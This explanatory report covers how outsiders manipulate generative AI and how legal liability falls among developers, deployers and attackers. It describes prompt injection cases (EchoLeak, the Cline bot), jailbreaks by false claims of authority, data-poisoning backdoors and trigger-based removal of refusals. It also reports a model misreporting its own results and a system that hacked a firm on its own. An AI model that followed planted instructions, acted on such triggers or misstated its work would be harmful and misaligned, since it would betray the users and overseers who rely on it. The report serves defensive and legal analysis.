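# Manipulation of generative AI by third parties and the question of who is liable

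## What is third-party manipulation of an AI system, and who could be liable for it?

Third-party manipulation of an AI system occurs when someone other than the companies that make and run the system deliberately steers it towards output or actions those companies meant to prevent. This report concerns generative systems, which produce text, images or computer code on request. A growing number are also agents, which use tools to act, for example by sending email, running programs or making payments. A manipulator may be a customer who persuades a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse, a stranger who hides an instruction in a page the system will read, or a programmer who downloads a model and removes its protections. When someone is harmed as a result, courts have to decide which of several parties pays, and the one who behaved worst is often anonymous or has no money.

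In a hypothetical case, an online shop puts an assistant on its website to answer questions and take orders. The shop pays another company for access to the underlying model. An outsider with no connection to either business posts a product review containing an instruction for the assistant to send payment details to an address he controls. When a customer asks whether the product is any good, the assistant reads the reviews, follows the instruction and sends her payment details to the outsider, who uses them to steal $100,000.

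The company that trained the model and makes it available is the developer. The shop is the deployer, because it put the model into service for others. The customer is the user, because she gives the assistant its instructions through the shop's website. The outsider is not a user, because he has no account, agreed to no terms, and only wrote text that the system later read. The victim here is the customer, but in other cases it is the shop or someone who has never used the system. One company can fill two roles, as OpenAI does when it offers its own models to the public through ChatGPT. Other firms may also supply training data, test the model or rent out the computers it runs on.

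### How a model takes instructions

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. It consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights or parameters, as the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Software converts the user's words into numbers, multiplies these by the weights and converts the result back into words. The developer sets the weights by training. First it feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. At this stage the model can only continue a text. Further training, much of it on examples of instructions paired with good responses, makes the model do what people ask and refuse some requests.

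Training gives the shop's assistant a tendency to obey the shop and ignore the reviews, and this tendency holds most of the time. No programmer has written a line of code that makes the assistant behave this way, as one would in ordinary software.

The shop can write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives along with whatever the user types. The prompt might tell the assistant to be polite, to discuss only the shop's goods and never to disclose payment details. The customer's question and the text of the reviews are then added as further input. The model therefore receives instructions and reading material in the same form, which makes the planted sentence possible. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, warns that attackers expect and easily get round layouts that place the user's words above or below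 the system's instructions to help the model tell them apart.

Usage of the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" varies. A jailbreak is input from the user that gets a model to do something it should refuse, often by wrapping the request in a story or a false claim of authority. Prompt injection, in the narrower sense, means instructions hidden in material the model reads. *AI Insights* uses the term more broadly to include crafted input from users, and calls the hidden kind "indirect". The narrower sense is more useful for questions of liability because it separates what users do from what third parties do to them.

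A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful output or action. Some safeguards, like refusal training, are built into the model. Others are outside it, including filters and human reviewers that look for suspicious requests, checks on a user's age or profession, limits on what an agent may do, and the power to close an account. Ramakrishnan calls such protections "decidedly imperfect" but substantial, at least where the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

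That condition matters because most of the strongest models are available only through the developer's servers. Users reach them through a website, and businesses such as the shop connect their own software through a programming interface, but neither ever holds the weights. The developer can watch for abuse, correct flaws it discovers after release, or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. A person with modest technical skill can then train the refusals away, and the developer will not see it happen or be able to recall the copy. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to take any precautions before release. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting customers train a modified copy that stays on the developer's servers, or giving a powerful model to vetted organisations first. A thief who copies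 the weights of a closed model has the same freedom with them as someone who downloaded an open one.

### Who means harm, and who suffers it

The word "misuse" covers situations that have little in common legally. It helps to sort them by who intended the harm and who suffered it.

In the most familiar case, a user harms an outsider. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company that releases a model without reasonable safeguards, after which a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. A real dispute concerns Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexual images of women and children that people had made with Grok. xAI says it blocks users from making such images where they are illegal, according to The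 Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. However, a user is a manipulator only if there was a safeguard to defeat. If users got the images simply by asking, it is harder for xAI to blame them alone.

In the shop example, an outsider harms the user or the deployer. The customer meant no harm and asked an ordinary question about a product. Sometimes the business itself is the target. *AI Insights* mentions "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the deployer's bill for using the model until the service is no longer viable.

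When a user gets past the safeguards and harms himself, the manipulator and the victim are the same person, and the claim usually comes from the family. *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of an underage user, is among the suits that raise this issue. California's Civil Code generally makes people liable for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care, except so far as the injured person has "willfully or by want of ordinary care, brought the injury upon themselves", as quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316*. That exception may do little to help a company when the user was a child or was visibly in crisis, and the safeguard existed to protect such a person.

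Lastly, a system can misbehave without anyone manipulating it. For example, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after one of the company's systems hacked another firm "on its own", as Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

These cases are easy to tell apart on paper but may be much harder for the victim to distinguish. A customer who sees only that her money is gone can't tell whether the assistant followed a planted instruction or simply malfunctioned. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

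### The minimum of law

Someone who suffers harm can sue for compensation under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In the United States, judges have made most of this law state by state, so there are fifty related versions. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove four elements:

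- Duty: the defendant owed her a duty of care. People and companies generally owe one to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of bodily injury or property damage, with or without a contract.
- Breach: the defendant did less than a reasonable person would have done. Courts look at expert opinion, at safety statutes and at what others in the industry do. A developer that skips a precaution its competitors all take is in a weak position.
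- Cause: the breach led to the harm, and the harm was of a foreseeable kind. Another person's crime in the middle of the chain can break the link, and much of the argument about manipulation turns on when it does.
- Damage: she suffered a loss of a kind for which the law of negligence gives compensation.

The shop's customer would struggle to establish the first and last of these because she lost only money. Negligence law broadly protects people against injury and property damage, but it imposes no duty to protect a stranger from purely financial loss without a contract, invited reliance or some other special relationship. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly, and New York's highest court refused to let the lender recover for the carelessness. Ramakrishnan applies this rule to a developer whose carelessly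 built sales agent defrauds a consumer, and finds that the developer owes nothing under orthodox doctrine. He thinks this result is plainly wrong and calls it a "remedial black hole".

The customer has a contract with the shop but probably none with the developer, so the gap mostly protects the developer. Her lawyer could reply that theft is an attack on her property, and that the rule does not cover losses caused by an invasion of property rights. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that. Specialists have not always emphasized the rule either. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, counted a model that hacks into bank accounts to make money for its user among the cases where existing law could plausibly make the developer liable. They did not discuss the rule on financial loss there.

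Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm its activity caused, however careful it was. The classic examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. Someone could argue that developing very powerful AI belongs on this list, but judges rarely add to it. They also typically stop applying the rule to a manufacturer once the dangerous thing has left its possession, which would shield the developers of most downloaded models.

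Product liability is the special law for makers and sellers of defective goods. It mixes strict liability with rules that come close to negligence, although people often describe it simply as strict. A claimant might argue that the assistant had a design defect, meaning that its design made it less safe than the law requires. She would first have to establish that a model is a product and not a service. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled this point for software. Even if models count as products, the law would cover only those that a company sells or distributes commercially, which may exclude many free downloads and would exclude stolen weights.

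Employers are also liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, under a rule called vicarious liability, and several scholars want to treat AI systems like employees for this purpose. Ramakrishnan objects that courts would then judge the model's conduct when they should judge the developer's. For example, a user who wants instructions for a chemical weapon might persuade a model that the purpose is defensive. Even if the model made every enquiry that a reasonable person would make, the developer could still have been careless, for instance by running no monitoring that would have detected the pattern in the user's messages.

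None of these rules lets the customer sue the assistant. A defendant has to be a legal person, which means a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as a person. An AI system is neither. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, assumes this for English law, and American writers assume the same. The Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales, has raised the possibility of changing it. Its *AI and the Law* (2025) warns of "liability gaps", cases where an AI system does harm and no human or company is liable. But making the system a legal person would achieve little unless it also owned assets. The commission noted that letting AI systems hold funds would be complicated and that developers might use the systems as "liability shields", according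 to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

### Why each can point to another

That leaves the developer, the shop and the outsider, and each of them has something to say about the other two.

The shop can argue that it bought a general-purpose model it could neither inspect nor retrain, and that it wrote a sensible system prompt forbidding exactly what happened. The model followed a stranger's instructions anyway, and only the developer could have trained it to do better. The shop can also argue that the thief who took the money is responsible for the loss.

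The developer replies that it supplies the same model to many businesses and did not decide what this shop would connect it to. The shop gave the assistant access to payment details and also let it read text that anyone on the internet can post. Keeping the payment details separate from that text, or asking the customer to confirm before any payment data left the system, would have prevented the theft without changing the model. The developer also blames the thief.

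If the outsider is ever found, he can argue that he only wrote a review, that he broke no password and never entered the shop's computers, and that the shop's own assistant sent the data. This is a weak defense for using stolen payment details, but a stronger one under statutes written with break-ins in mind.

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence may not defend themselves by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*, and it applies to both the developer and the shop. But the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. The two companies can therefore still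 blame each other and the thief, and how a court would divide the $100,000 among them depends on rules that differ from state to state.

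## How do outsiders turn generative AI systems to harm?

The planted review in the shop example works because a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should treat only as information.

Programmers have mostly solved a similar problem in older software. Many websites used to put visitors' form entries directly into database commands. An attacker could type a command where the site expected a surname, and the database would run it. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of such commands. Websites can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models may never have an equally complete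 fix. A model only calculates a likely next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it, that line is part of the same calculation as the recruiter's instructions. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because an attacker can manipulate it into using powers that the attacker lacks.

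Developers use special markers to label text as coming from the user, from an outside source such as a web page, or from the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels work. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels themselves. When they then tested text that sounded like a user but was labelled as outside material, the classifier mostly identified it as the user's words. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The explanation is less certain for closed models, because outside researchers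 normally have access to the internals of open-weight models only.

### Requests that look ordinary

Some people who misuse a model hardly have to trick it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to write and rewrite political news for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on the articles.

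Rewriting an article to a set length and slant is routine office work, so a single request would have revealed little of the deception, which lay mainly in what the agency did with the articles afterwards. The agency needed only an account to make these requests. Anthropic could see them and eventually connected the sites to one operator, while readers saw only what looked like news. Such an operation can hurt people who have no part in it, such as a politician defamed in an article. In this case, Anthropic found little sign that real people had read the articles, so it is hard to identify anyone who suffered a loss.

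Asking an AI system for harmful help is hard to distinguish from tricking it. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write propaganda for a radio station and to score its staff on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and carried on. When the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused outright, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. Claude raised no objection to most of the operator's requests. A court would have to examine each request separately to decide whether the operator had defeated a safeguard.

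### Jailbreaks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

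Claude is trained to avoid harmful work, so the group's operators claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and told the model it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

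Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company closed accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The victims were much less able to understand what had happened. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on widely available security tools, so a victim's own records would probably show a break-in but not that an AI system had carried it out. Only Anthropic had the conversations in which the operators lied about who they were. This complicates a lawsuit, because the best evidence that a user deceived the model belongs to a company the victim might want to sue. The public account of the campaign also comes from Anthropic.

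Such campaigns no longer require a state. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same methods among every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals acting alone. Anthropic also examined 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, but these reflect only the misuse it detected. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency has disclosed the country's first data breach of this kind.

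### Prompt injection

Closing accounts does little against prompt injection, because the attacker does not need one.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a stranger could make it leak confidential data by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which did not require the employee to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot about her work, it could retrieve the stranger's email along with her other material, and it would then follow the instructions in the email. Copilot's answer caused her own software to send the data to the attacker's server. The instructions also kept Copilot from mentioning the email, so at most she would have noticed a broken image.

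Microsoft had installed a filter against this kind of attack, along with other barriers, and the researchers got past all of them. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it in June. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" against a product in real use, but it was a demonstration, and there was no evidence that any criminal had used it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, had already seen attacks of this type on a dozen products. He expects them wherever one system combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out.

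In February 2026 an attack reached users of Cline, a coding assistant whose makers used an AI bot to sort bug reports that anyone could submit. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recounts that on February 9 the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to exploit the bot. Eight days later an unknown person used the same flaw to release an unauthorised version of Cline. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) attributes the release to a compromised publishing token, the credential that lets someone issue new versions. The altered version installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who updated. Cline replaced the altered version after about eight hours.

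*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) explains how the token was lost. The attacker put an instruction in the title of a bug report, and the bot carried it out. The headline slightly overstates the facts. It is based on about 4,000 downloads, and Cline points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the release contained no malicious code. Still, OpenClaw has full access to the computer it runs on, and the users had not agreed to install it or had any dealings with the bot. The flaw had been public for eight days by then, so it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

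Criminals have also tried to profit from manipulating AI systems. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking thief who planted instructions in the automated test environment of a company that sells AI services and obtained the credentials stored there, including keys to several developers' models. The thief then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased version of Claude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Researchers also keep finding vulnerabilities. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists four teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

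The planted text may remain in a mailbox or on a web page, but it rarely includes its author's real name. Whether anyone can reconstruct what the system did with the text depends largely on the deployer. David C advises businesses to record enough to spot suspicious activity, including, if necessary, all of the model's inputs and outputs and every use of a tool. Failed attempts to use a tool are especially worth watching, since an attacker will probably have to practise. Without such records, the shop's customer might never be able to prove that a review caused her loss.

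### Data poisoning

An attacker can also start much earlier, by publishing documents where a developer is likely to collect them for training. If the attack works, the finished model contains a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a certain trigger phrase.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because they learn from so much text that even a tiny percentage is an impractical amount to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned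 document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained a model on each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The models produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, so a developer's usual tests could easily miss the problem.

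Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment does not establish that 250 documents could teach a leading model, which is far larger, the more complex behaviour of stealing data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

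Getting 250 documents into the training data is also not easy. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much training data. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. About 72% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove poor material. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13% chance per page that a planted comment gets through. An attacker would therefore have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

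That calculation may make the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the documents in the earlier experiment averaged about 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The comments shifted the models' preferences, but later training to follow instructions removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one ten times larger kept under 15%.

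All of this is laboratory work. In a real case, the harm would fall on whoever was using the model when the trigger appeared, possibly years after the attacker planted the text. The developer might still have the documents in its archive but would have to know what to look for. *AI Insights* lists a quicker variant that involves no training: the attacker puts malicious material into the sources that a finished system consults. For questions of evidence, this variant is much closer to prompt injection.

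### Altered open weights

Someone altering an open-weight model can train away its refusals or, more subtly, train it to drop them only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues tried the second method on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it further on examples in which harmful requests were refused unless the trigger followed the request. The altered model generally refused harmful requests without the trigger and complied with them when it was present. The researchers were imitating an attacker who contaminates somebody else's training data, but anyone who downloads the model could make the same change without having to hide it from a developer.

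This experiment hurt nobody, but it suggests that someone who alters a model could harm two groups: the people he uses it against, and the businesses and individuals who download his copy believing it is safe, perhaps along with their customers. A business that tested such a copy with ordinary harmful requests would see it refuse them. Meta would have no record of the changes. Souly and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers retrain through its own service. In that case OpenAI received the training examples and had at least a chance to inspect them.

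### Stolen access

Developers recognise a business customer's software by its API key, a secret string of characters that works like a password. Customers often leave these keys in published code or apps by mistake, and thieves search for them.

In the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched among the keys so that its requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets. The hacktivist also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns, and later published a site where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. These people had no relationship with Anthropic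 or with the customers whose keys were stolen.

Criminals also trade in such access. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and used its software to steal their Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers. Anthropic observes that a stolen credential gives a criminal something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover. The cover matters most for liability, because the developer's records show the name of the legitimate customer, who may be billed for the activity and be the first to be accused. In another case, attackers used one victim's key for about three weeks to target other organisations.

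Attackers can also combine these routes. The thief who used prompt injection to trick one company's test environment into giving up its keys then used them to attack others in that company's name. Anthropic stresses that the keys came from its customers' systems and that the thief never breached its own. That may well be right, but Anthropic's account also places any carelessness with the customers.

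What a victim can prove, and against whom, depends heavily on who has the records.

| Route | Who acts | Access needed | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking requests | A user | An account | Requests in the developer's records; whatever the user publishes |
| Jailbreak | A user | An account | The conversation in the developer's records; little at the victim's end that points to AI |
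| Prompt injection | An outsider | A place to put text that the system will read | The planted text, if it survives; the deployer's logs, if it keeps any |
| Data poisoning | Anyone who can publish online or supply training data | None to the model itself | Documents somewhere in the training data; odd behaviour after the trigger |
| Altered open weights | Anyone with a copy | The weights and modest technical skill | The altered copy, if someone finds it; nothing in the original developer's records |
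| Stolen access | A thief, or someone who buys from one | Another customer's key or login | Requests in the developer's records under the wrong name |

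## How well do technical defences work, and who can apply them?

No single party can block every one of these routes, because each controls a different part of the system.

| Defence | Who can apply it | What it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer | Jailbreaks, some prompt injection | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Filters on input and output | Developer, sometimes deployer | Jailbreaks, some prompt injection | Harmless requests blocked or downgraded |
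| Account monitoring and bans | Developer | Repeated misuse, stolen access | Less privacy; harm may come first |
| Identity checks | Developer | Anonymous use of risky abilities | Delay and exclusion |
| Staged release | Developer | Early misuse of new abilities | Legitimate users wait |
| Permission limits and separation | Deployer, user | Damage from a manipulated agent | Lost function |
| Human approval | Deployer, user | Unwanted payments, messages and deletions | Delay and inattention |
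| Logs | Developer, deployer | Nothing directly, but they help prove what happened | Storage and privacy |

### Refusals and filters

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on sensitive but harmless requests paired with useful answers, until it can usually distinguish the two. Filters run alongside the model. Most are classifiers, smaller AI systems that estimate how likely a request or answer is to be harmful and block it if that likelihood is too high. Both methods rely on text to infer a person's purpose, so a convincing lie can defeat them.

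The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own experts attack these safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of harmful requests) for every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The effort required to break safeguards rose sharply in some areas. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Breaking the first took an expert ten minutes and a publicly known technique, while breaking the second took over seven hours and a new technique. This fortyfold difference comes from only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives about five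 hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Using attacks from a public competition, AISI found that a model's score on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defences. The hours experts need to break a model may also be an unreliable measure of its defences, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

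*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July test by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, of how well four leading models resist jailbreaks. The researchers automatically recombined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. They then estimated how many dollars an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

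Finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58, or $24 for hacking alone, and finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against, which bears directly on what reasonable care requires.

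OpenAI's own tests of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, also show a large improvement. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from the choice of test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so it expects those models to do badly. However, the system card's jailbreak tests leave out the filters that protect the model in ordinary use, which would stop some attacks that get past its refusals.

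### What strict filters cost

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with unusually cautious filters. When a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this switch happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Outsiders in a reward programme spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

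Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers very little, since every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison shows why a count of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger. The company is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing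 tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it.

A new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding work. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to catch many requests that are probably innocent, so that a small classifier error doesn't let anything dangerous through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

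The filter could also catch harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related downgrades by about 85% in testing. If the update did not meaningfully weaken protection, most of the biology requests the earlier filter caught were harmless.

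### Watching accounts and checking identities

A filter that checks one request at a time will miss an operation split into harmless-looking requests, as the state-sponsored hackers did in 2025. Developers therefore also look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and lets its monitoring systems use more of those users' history. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and through other companies' platforms, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This gives customers less privacy. Bans also tend to come late, and a banned user can return with a stolen key.

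Even a perfect reading of some requests would not reveal their purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or a thief preparing to attack it. OpenAI started the Trusted Access programme in February 2026 so that verified security professionals would face fewer obstacles than ordinary users. Members still may not steal data, spread malicious software or test systems without permission. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added further levels of access for people willing to prove more about themselves.

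Individual applicants must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 1, 2026, they have also needed a passkey tied to a physical device, so a stolen password alone no longer opens the account. The ID check can help a victim identify someone to sue, though it cannot stop a verified professional from committing a crime. It also excludes legitimate researchers who lack the right documents or do not want to hand them over.

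### Holding a model back

A developer can also release a model in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security teams and providers of critical software. It restricted the model's successor, Mythos 5, in the same way. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, then planned to give a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities first.

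On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Release therefore depends on the quality of a safeguard, though Anthropic itself judges when the safeguard is good enough. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards and testing, a statement claimants may well quote.

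Staging only delays wider access to a model's abilities. The cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so others will eventually offer it with weaker safeguards or none. AISI still values the delay because defenders can use it to repair software and prepare.

The developer of an open-weight model can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less for anyone to unlock. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training could undo it.

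### How often prompt injection still works

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that generates prompt injections. In the company's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also publishes results from Gray Swan, an outside testing company, which look considerably worse. Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, use of software tools and control of a computer. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

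The attacks and the counting methods both differed. If each attempt were independent, a model that resisted 99.79% of attempts would still fail against about 3% of attackers who tried 15 times. Someone who posts product reviews can try far more often at almost no cost.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The deployer can make a successful injection much less useful to an attacker. Suppose the shop divides its assistant in two. One copy of the model reads the reviews and returns a star rating, and ordinary software rejects anything other than a number from one to five. Another copy talks to the customer and takes orders but never sees the reviews. The payment details stay in a conventional program that sends them only to the shop's bank. Even if an instruction planted in a review took complete control of the first copy, it could only produce a wrong rating.

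This is a firmer guarantee than a filter can give, because an attacker can reword a malicious sentence until the filter misses it. No wording will give the first copy access to payment details or a way to send them. The shop does not need to know what an attacker intended, or even that there was one, and new jailbreaks do not weaken the protection. It also limits the damage if the model has a hidden backdoor or makes a mistake.

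In return, the shop's assistant can no longer quote a review or answer an unusual question about what buyers thought. The loss is greater for other products. An office assistant that never saw messages from strangers would be safe from the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, but it could not summarise an inbox. A deployer who wants that feature can instead remove the assistant's ability to send information out, or restrict the files it can open while it is reading outside mail.

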